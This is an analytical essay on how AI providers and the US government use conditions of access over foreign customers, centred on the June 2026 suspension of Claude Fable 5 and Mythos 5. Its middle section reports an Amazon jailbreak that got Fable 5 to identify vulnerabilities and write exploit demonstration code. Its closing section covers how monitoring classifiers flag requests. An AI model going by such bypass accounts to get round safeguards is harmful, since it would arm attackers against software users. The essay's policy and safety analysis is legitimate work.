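Supporters and critics of access conditions mostly argue about whether they work. A third view is that providers and their home government shouldn't have this power over other countries, even if the conditions work.

### The objection

When Portugal's parliament requires a person to review insurance decisions, voters who dislike the rule can vote for someone else, and insurers can challenge it in court. An insurer that objects to the same requirement in Anthropic's usage policy has one main remedy, which is to switch suppliers. That is normal in business, and few people mind when switching is easy. But as switching gets harder, the provider's conditions become more effective, and the claim that customers freely agreed to them becomes weaker.

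A provider also has to obey its own government, which can take over tools built for safety and use them to win a trade dispute or punish a company it dislikes. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a domestic example. If the White House secretly picks who gets new models early, it could give the Republican National Committee access before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. It could also favour one foreign government over another.

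### The reply

Every developer trains some refusals and habits into its model, so a Kenyan ministry that avoids Anthropic's usage policy by running a Chinese open-weight model still starts with a foreign company's decisions, although it can change them if it has the skill.

The rule-maker would be more accountable if it published its criteria, so that customers knew what they had to do, and let them appeal mistakes. Allied governments could also help write and apply the rules. Amodei asked for some of this in a June 2026 essay, saying that any power to block models should come with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

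These protections would mostly help Americans. The Kenyan ministry has no representative in Congress, so it would need Kenya's government, or an international body Kenya belongs to, to have a say in the criteria. Allied participation is therefore the part of the reply that is hardest to achieve and matters most to customers abroad.

### The June 2026 suspension

Until 2026 all this was largely hypothetical for AI models. On 9 June that year, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets defenders use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

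Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known.

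On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

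Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

If the company had already verified everyone's nationality, it could have cut off foreigners and kept serving Americans. Identity checks are useful for catching criminals, but they would also make it easier for a government to cut off other countries. Americans' loss of access probably helped end the suspension sooner. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued.

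Anthropic's main objection was that no provider knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, all frontier providers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. It wanted any government decision to block a release to follow a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's later tests support its position on the technical question. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.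 If so, the department's order is hard to reconcile with its own experts' finding.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list had more than 100 organisations, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The more dangerous model came back first, but only for organisations the government had approved.

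Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

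Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It passes blocked requests to an older model, and it flags more harmless coding requests than before. This is the best evidence from the episode that dependence can spread a safeguard. One government pressed one company, and within three weeks users around the world had a stricter filter. The gain in safety was probably small, because attackers could get the same help from weaker models. Foreign customers had no say in the change and could not have ended the suspension sooner.

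### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department usually publishes a list of controlled goods and technologies, which companies check to see whether they need an export licence. The department can also privately send one company an "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, with no period for public comment. The department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was new.

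For export law to apply, Anthropic has to be exporting something when an insurance clerk in Lisbon types a question. There are three candidates:

- **The model's weights.** These are the easiest to treat as controlled technology. But a closed model's weights stay on the servers, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.
- **The model's answers.** The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's order covered the models themselves and identified no such answers or items.
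- **Access to the running model.** This best fits what Lutnick ordered, but the department had taken the opposite position for years. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

The government's best argument for the third candidate is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access might therefore eventually reveal some of what the weights contain. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where an engineer can, with enough effort, reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program. Yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the machine-readable version. The possibility of copying a model through its answers seems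 no stronger a reason for control.

Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate this kind of use. The House passed it in January 2026, which it would have had little reason to do if the department already had that power.

The letter's other legal ground was a rule on military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about such users. That worry would justify refusing a Russian agency much more easily than refusing the Lisbon clerk. Overall, the department had a decent case for controlling the weights but a poor one for controlling ordinary use abroad. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, before anyone had settled the question.

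The closest precedent was the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of model weights and capped chip exports to some countries. The Trump administration dropped it that May, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". The rule had serious faults, but it was public, so a ministry in Kenya could check what applied. Customers could read the June letter only because Bloomberg published it, four days after they had lost access.

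### From one letter to a list of approved partners

The June letter came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Voluntary AI Review Process and Cybersecurity* describes the programme the order set up. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how strong a model's hacking abilities must be for the programme to cover it. Developers can show covered models to the government for up to 30 days before release, and can work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get early access to protect critical infrastructure. The order states that the programme is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement.

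On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it didn't think this should become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the programme was a system of compulsory approval from the start. Later testimony supports this. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's process. A company that had just seen its competitor's best product disappear overnight could hardly treat a request as optional.

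Kessler also said that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review, and that none was required. Asked about regulation, he replied that more of it didn't equate "to more national security". He is partly right, since a months-long public consultation would be useless against a jailbreak that criminals were already exploiting. But the need for speed only justifies acting before a review, and doesn't explain why there should be none afterwards.

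Before June, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who got early access. By mid-July the Trump administration was dictating the choice, two people told CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases.

Early access for defenders has a clear safety purpose. The list could also encourage safer conduct more widely if companies could earn a place on it by, say, patching quickly and reporting incidents, and knew that they could. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after in corporate America, and companies as confused about how the scheme works.

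The administration finalised its framework for the programme in August but didn't publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the big companies had read it, while open-source developers were largely left out. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

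Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of what a new model can attack would help attackers. The rules for joining a list of defenders are much less sensitive. Anthropic has shown that at least some criteria can be public. It is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how much capability the user gains, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two measures, based on Anthropic's evidence. A published scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. But suppliers and their partners are writing it, and Anthropic names no foreign government among them.

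### Allies and the British testers

The European Union lost its access to Mythos days after getting it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered it in early June, after weeks of negotiation. At the G7 summit that month, there were attempts to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable systems. Such a scheme could give allies a share in the decisions, but Chatham House worries that limiting it to certain countries would increase fears of a gap between those with access and those without. Every organisation on the American list of 26 June was from the United States.

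Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous capabilities, and it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic didn't give the institute its next model, Mythos 5.1.

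Securing American systems first is a real security aim, and a delay of a few days might do little harm. But the institute looks for the same kind of weakness that caused the June suspension. Withholding models from the institute means fewer experts check them for such weaknesses before release, so on balance the request was probably bad for safety, even for Americans.

The administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Developers may share models with the institute again, but sharing is voluntary, and the institute has no more right to the next model than it had to Mythos 5.1.

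### A customer that refuses conditions

The US government is also an unusually powerful customer of the providers. On 5 June 2026, a national security directive instructed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House reports that some experts see this as a response to a legal battle between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

That dispute began over the terms for military use of Anthropic's models on classified systems. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before. Soon afterwards, OpenAI signed its own agreement to work on classified systems. When the export order arrived in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

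This is evidence against the idea that a provider can impose conditions on governments. Anthropic had little leverage over the Pentagon because OpenAI was a ready alternative, and the Pentagon could hurt Anthropic in ways that no insurer can. The directive will also make it harder for American officials to ask other countries to accept limits on their use of AI, since those countries can reply that the United States refuses such limits itself. But the break with Anthropic wasn't complete, as its engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries.

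The feud has led some to suspect that the June suspension was a punishment. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But the original complaint came from Amazon, which had money at stake in Anthropic's success, and two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Fear of the models' hacking abilities seems the likelier main motive, though the feud probably made officials less willing to hear Anthropic out. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and foreign customers have to allow for both.

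### The position in December 2026

By early December, Congress still hadn't decided who should hold this power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Such a law could give companies the defined process that Anthropic asked for in June, and foreign customers could at least read it. Until one passes, the department can send another letter like Lutnick's, and Kessler's testimony suggests it still thinks it has the authority to do so.

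## How far the world depends on a few providers

Conditions of access, whoever sets them, will bind only customers that lack a good alternative. Those customers may depend on foreign chips, a foreign cloud company or a foreign model, and usually on all three.

### Chips, clouds and models

Chips are the most concentrated of the three. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the figure at perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. But a chip keeps working after its maker stops selling. Under a ban on new sales, a Kenyan ministry with its own Nvidia chips would fall behind gradually, as other countries bought better ones.

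A cloud company can cut a customer off much faster. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A customer that loses its cloud account loses whatever it was running there, including open-weight models, which their developers could not have taken away.

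A closed model can disappear just as quickly, but it is the easiest of the three to replace. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantive providers that offer closed models through an API.

### Who uses which models

Measures of spending and traffic give very different pictures. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Estimates cited there put the whole generative AI market at $175 billion to $200 billion, which would give the two companies 53 to 60 percent. That range is rough because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its cut, and because both totals extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI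 as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

On OpenRouter, by contrast, Chinese models' share of traffic rose from around 20 percent in June 2025 to 48 percent a year later, according to the asset manager Evli, which cites Bloomberg. Graylin and Rosenwasser's figure of 61 percent covers only the top models. OpenRouter's customers are developers who chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. Its data exclude ChatGPT subscribers and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or through Bedrock.

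The spending and traffic figures can both be accurate, because Chinese models are cheaper. If two models handle equal traffic and one charges a tenth as much, the cheaper one gets 9 percent of the revenue. Spending is probably the better guide to leverage, since customers have little reason to pay more for a frontier model unless they think it is worth it. But the traffic shows that many developers already have a working alternative, and Fortune (2026) reports that American start-ups and Fortune 500 companies are quietly using Chinese models too. None of these figures breaks down use by the customer's country, so they don't show how dependent Portugal or Kenya is.

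A third measure counts business relationships. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, collected more than 13,000 public documents and had a language model extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. Their cleaned map has 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links, and the best-connected organisations are Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. To measure concentration they use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

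HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one company's share of the links, and 1/HHI is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI. That number is about 18 for chips and other computing hardware, out of 740 companies, and about 28 for models, out of 1,204.

The map gives a small partnership the same weight as a huge contract. Revenue figures suggest that customers have much less choice than 28 equal suppliers would give them. If OpenAI earns $40 billion and Anthropic $65 billion out of a total of $200 billion, their squared shares alone add up to 0.146, so the market is at least as concentrated as one with seven equal companies. The map probably also undercounts Chinese suppliers, because Cen and colleagues searched in English, from San Francisco, starting from 36 developers that include DeepSeek and Alibaba but not Moonshot or Z.ai.

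The paper concludes that concentration is rising, but its evidence is mixed. The share held by the best-connected tenth has trended upwards. However, 1/HHI has also trended upwards, which by the paper's definition indicates falling concentration.

The map is more useful for showing how access passes from one company to another. For example, it shows ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. OpenAI's conditions reach the final user only if they still apply after this kind of resale.

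### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They cite the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* in turn cites a chart from June 2025, in which Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 percent. (A GPU cluster is a large group of AI chips that work together.)

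The chart supports a weaker claim than the one people now make. The dataset behind it covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, and some of those clusters did work unrelated to AI. Epoch AI considered the sample broadly representative but has since retired the dataset. The Chinese figures are the least certain, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

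In a newer estimate based on customs records, Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, for a combined share of about 82 percent. Smuggling makes China's share hard to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's total.

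Only the American share is relevant to judging leverage, so the two countries' shares should not be added together. Chips in China don't give an American provider leverage over the Portuguese insurer. If anything, they reduce it, because Chinese developers use them to build an alternative the insurer could use. The American share somewhat understates American control, since American cloud companies also own data centres abroad.

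### What national projects change

Many governments are trying to depend less on the United States and China. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts these projects outside those two countries. A project qualifies if it has a formal government commitment backed by money or other resources, an explicit national purpose, and a real investment in AI infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for models and data. The first edition, in April, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions (Chavez, 2026, *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*). By August, CNAS had found 184 projects in 67 countries, counting those announced up to June.

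More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half the projects have a known American partner. CNAS defines "partner" broadly, as anyone whose technology the project critically depends on, with or without an agreement. If a ministry downloads Meta's open-weight Llama model, Meta therefore counts as a partner, even though it couldn't take the model back. The index also excludes governments that only buy API access, the kind of dependence that gives frontier providers the most leverage. It is therefore better evidence of who supplies national projects than of how much any government depends on Claude or ChatGPT.

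National data centres often replace one American supplier with another. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" is an Oracle installation with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Government data stays in the emirate, but Abu Dhabi needs Oracle to run the service and Nvidia to upgrade it. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index. CNAS concludes that such projects only shift dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

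Some kinds of dependence are much easier to exploit than others. In South Korea, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained its own 519-billion-parameter model on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, then published the weights. The US government could stop SK Telecom from buying more chips, but it couldn't switch off the model.

Few countries have got that far. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and 40 percent of the countries in the index have a single project. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that models built from scratch now make up about 40 percent of national model projects but that all lag far behind the frontier. Some are still good enough for their purpose. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this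 better than one of Meta's Llama models.

Most of the other model projects adapt a foreign open-weight model. Of the 25 that name their base model, 14 use Llama. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 and now appear in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Kazakhstan.

### How long a lead lasts

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models depend on what the tests measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to estimate how long ago a closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

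| Measure | How far the best open-weight models lag |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Capabilities index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

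The private benchmarks may be the best guide to unfamiliar work, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. The lead seems to be between three and ten months, and it isn't obviously shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

The 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, so a customer that won't use Chinese models and chooses Ergo accepts nearly twice the lag.

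According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling every 5.5 months. Open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, so closed models can manage tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. When the best closed model can do a 12-hour job at that success rate, the best open-weight model can do a 7-hour one. The difference is a big advantage to a software company that leaves agents to work overnight, but it matters little to the insurer, whose questions would take an employee ten minutes.

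A customer that needs a fixed level of ability can therefore switch from a closed model to an open one within a year, often much sooner. But a customer that always needs the best model available can never switch, because the closed models keep improving.

### Routine work is cheap to move

Prices fall even faster than the gap closes. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at a rate of 13-fold a year, so the rate varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold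 a year.

Routine work also has a ceiling. Once the claims assistant reliably finds the policy number and the date of the accident, a cleverer model adds nothing. Suppose the finished work is worth 110 to the insurer whichever model does it, and the frontier model costs 10 to run. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model cost 60 percent as much as the closed leader in September, which would make its cost 6. Then F is 100 and A is 104. With a switching cost of 5, the most the insurer will accept in conditions is:

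100 − (104 − 5) = 1

In this example, the frontier provider has almost no leverage, and its only source is the inconvenience of switching. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that open models will take a growing share of this kind of repetitive work.

However, Kimi K3 needs a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H200 holds about 140 gigabytes, so a customer would need 20 of them to hold the model, plus more memory to handle requests. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI chips and memory are both in short supply. A two-person start-up in Lima would have to rent the hardware, quite possibly from Amazon or Microsoft. It would then still be subject to the cloud company's terms and the US government, though not to Anthropic's usage policy.

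Smaller models can make customers even less dependent on the frontier providers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. A customer satisfied with last year's abilities can therefore run such a model on its own desktop computer.

### Why several providers have less leverage than one

So far the insurer's alternative has been an open-weight model, but it could also switch to another frontier provider. In the original example, the frontier model was worth 100 and switching cost 5, so a single provider could impose conditions costing the insurer up to 20. If a second frontier provider offers a model worth 98 without the conditions, that limit falls to 100 − (98 − 5) = 7. The Pentagon similarly turned to OpenAI, whose terms suited it, after finding Anthropic's unsuitable.

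Shared conditions would restore the limit to 20, but each provider would gain customers by quietly relaxing them. A government can solve this by requiring every provider to impose them. Providers can also independently copy one another's published policies, which is legal but fragile. An explicit agreement would hold better, but it would be subject to antitrust law.

American law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a joint promise by AI providers to refuse customers who skip safety tests could look like a boycott. Good intentions are not much of a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

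On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Public statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. A signed pact on conditions of access would be much easier to prove, so even if this suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to worry about such a pact.

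Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance is probably enough to let companies share information about jailbreaks or agree on a scale for their severity, since neither restricts whom a company serves. It looks less adequate for a joint refusal to sell, because regulators can say they won't sue, but private customers still can, as the subscribers did. An exemption is risky because companies could use the same meetings to agree on prices, or on conditions that mainly hurt smaller rivals. A narrow exemption could cover only published safety conditions, require a regulator to review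 them, and expire on a set date. Even that wouldn't be enough for the Portuguese insurer's suppliers, who also have to obey European competition law.

### Which customers are most exposed

The customers most exposed to providers' conditions need the newest abilities, won't or can't use Chinese models, and have no hardware of their own. A bank's security team is a good example, because Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six or seven months behind in hacking skills. A software company whose agents do day-long jobs is another. Even these customers can usually choose among several frontier providers, so a condition that all the providers share affects them much more than one company's policy.

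A Kenyan ministry that uses AI to summarise letters is partly dependent on a few providers. It could change models in a few weeks, but if it rents its computing power from an American cloud, it is still subject to any conditions imposed there.

Customers with routine work and their own chips are the least exposed, along with developers who already route requests among many models. The Portuguese insurer could join them by buying some hardware and testing for a few months. It is only slightly exposed to a burdensome condition today, and its claims assistant will probably be even less exposed next year.

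## Do contracts and monitoring change what customers do?

A customer that can't easily leave a provider can still accept its terms and ignore them. There is much more evidence about what the terms say than about whether customers follow them, so this section starts with the terms themselves.

Klyman read 30 developers' policies as they stood in April 2024 and counted 127 different restrictions across them. Anthropic's policy had 69, OpenAI's had 46, and that of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had only 6. Twenty-six developers banned misinformation or disinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons. All 30 banned illegal content, though, which covers a good deal of what the shorter policies left out.

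The number of bans a developer lists doesn't reliably show how strict it is. Developers of open-weight models, which were least able to enforce their bans, listed 24.5 on average, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. Klyman suggests that a ban may be less of a burden to a developer that can't enforce it. The difference between the averages may not mean much, because it is small compared with the variation within each group, but Klyman's point is sound.

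Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, and Western governments didn't require enforcement. The EU's AI Act required developers to disclose their policies, and American companies had made similar voluntary commitments. China's 2023 rules went further, requiring providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use, including by warning users, limiting what they could do or cutting them off. So Chinese providers have conditions of access too, although some protect the state. The terms of DeepSeek and Baidu, for example, banned content "subverting state power".

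### Bans and duties

A ban on writing malware doesn't change what the Portuguese insurer does, because it never wanted to write any. A duty makes the insurer do something it might otherwise skip, such as having a claims expert check a refused claim. If access spreads safety practices among ordinary customers, it will mostly do so through duties.

The three largest American providers have broadly similar rules for using models to help make important decisions about people. OpenAI's *Usage policies* of November 2025 ban automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing and employment "without human review". The law firm Baker Donelson notes that OpenAI also bans tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, and that Anthropic had announced similar changes that August. Google has said since December 2024 that customers may automate high-stakes decisions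 if a human supervises. OpenAI and Google word these rules as limits on use, but a customer that wants to automate such decisions has to hire or assign someone to review or supervise them.

Anthropic is more specific about who that person must be. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one. A rule that requires only "human review" is easier to satisfy with an employee who approves outputs without checking them. Anthropic also sets requirements for machines. If a warehouse lets Claude steer a forklift around its staff, a qualified person must be able to stop the forklift at any time, and something other than the model must enforce the speed limit.

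The providers' rules differ more on products for children. According to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, while OpenAI lets several toymakers use its models and holds them responsible for keeping children safe. Anthropic allows such products if they follow extra guidelines. A toymaker can therefore avoid Google's ban by going to OpenAI. Switching among the three providers would do little for an insurer that wants to avoid human review.

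Providers can also change customers' duties quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic said its high-risk requirements applied only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. The insurer's assistant would have been hard to classify, because an employee reads the model's answer but a policyholder receives the decision. The current policy drops that distinction and lists "determining the outcome of a claim". This is clearer and probably better, but an insurer that last read the policy in 2025 could now be breaking it without knowing.

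### Do the duties reach the customer's customers?

Anthropic's policy formally binds its customers' users as well as its customers, but it changes what they do only if someone downstream reads the rules and applies them.

Klyman doubted that cloud companies were doing this, partly because the rules differ so much. For each pair of policies, Klyman calculated the share of the 127 categories that both banned or neither banned. That share was below 60% when Anthropic's policy was compared with that of any other developer whose models AWS sold, so AWS would have had to track at least 51 differences between Anthropic's rules and each of the others. Klyman found little evidence in 2024 that cloud companies had built the systems to do it. AWS now checks Fable 5 traffic for abuse, which is an improvement, but a check for serious misuse won't reveal whether an insurer told a policyholder that AI was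 involved.

Providers also pass duties on to customers more readily than they give them assurances. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) examined the terms of five providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All five sold their models "as is" and disclaimed any warranty of quality or accuracy. They generally capped their liability at $200 or whatever the customer had paid. The institute argued that this leaves small companies responsible for risks they can't assess. Making customers bear the loss has some merit, because it gives them a reason to test the models. An insurer has actuaries and lawyers who can do that, but a start-up in Lima probably doesn't, and would have to trust a model that comes with no warranty.

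Sometimes the provider doesn't know that the customer exists. Alilo, a Shenzhen company that makes toys for children up to six, advertised a talking rabbit as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. When the rabbit turned out to discuss sexual topics, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API traffic from Alilo's domain, as Harding (2025) reported in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Alilo may have bought access through a middleman, used an account in another name, or made up the claim. OpenAI said it was investigating. Almost a year later, the rabbit was still giving testers sexually explicit answers and telling them where to find dangerous items, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

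### From a flagged request to a suspension

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier that scores each request or answer. Classifiers make mistakes, and because dangerous requests are rare, most requests flagged by even a good classifier are harmless.

Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those but also flags one harmless request in 1,000. Out of 10 million requests, it would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 percent of the flagged requests would be dangerous, so a provider that suspended every flagged account would mostly suspend harmless users, such as nurses, novelists and security engineers.

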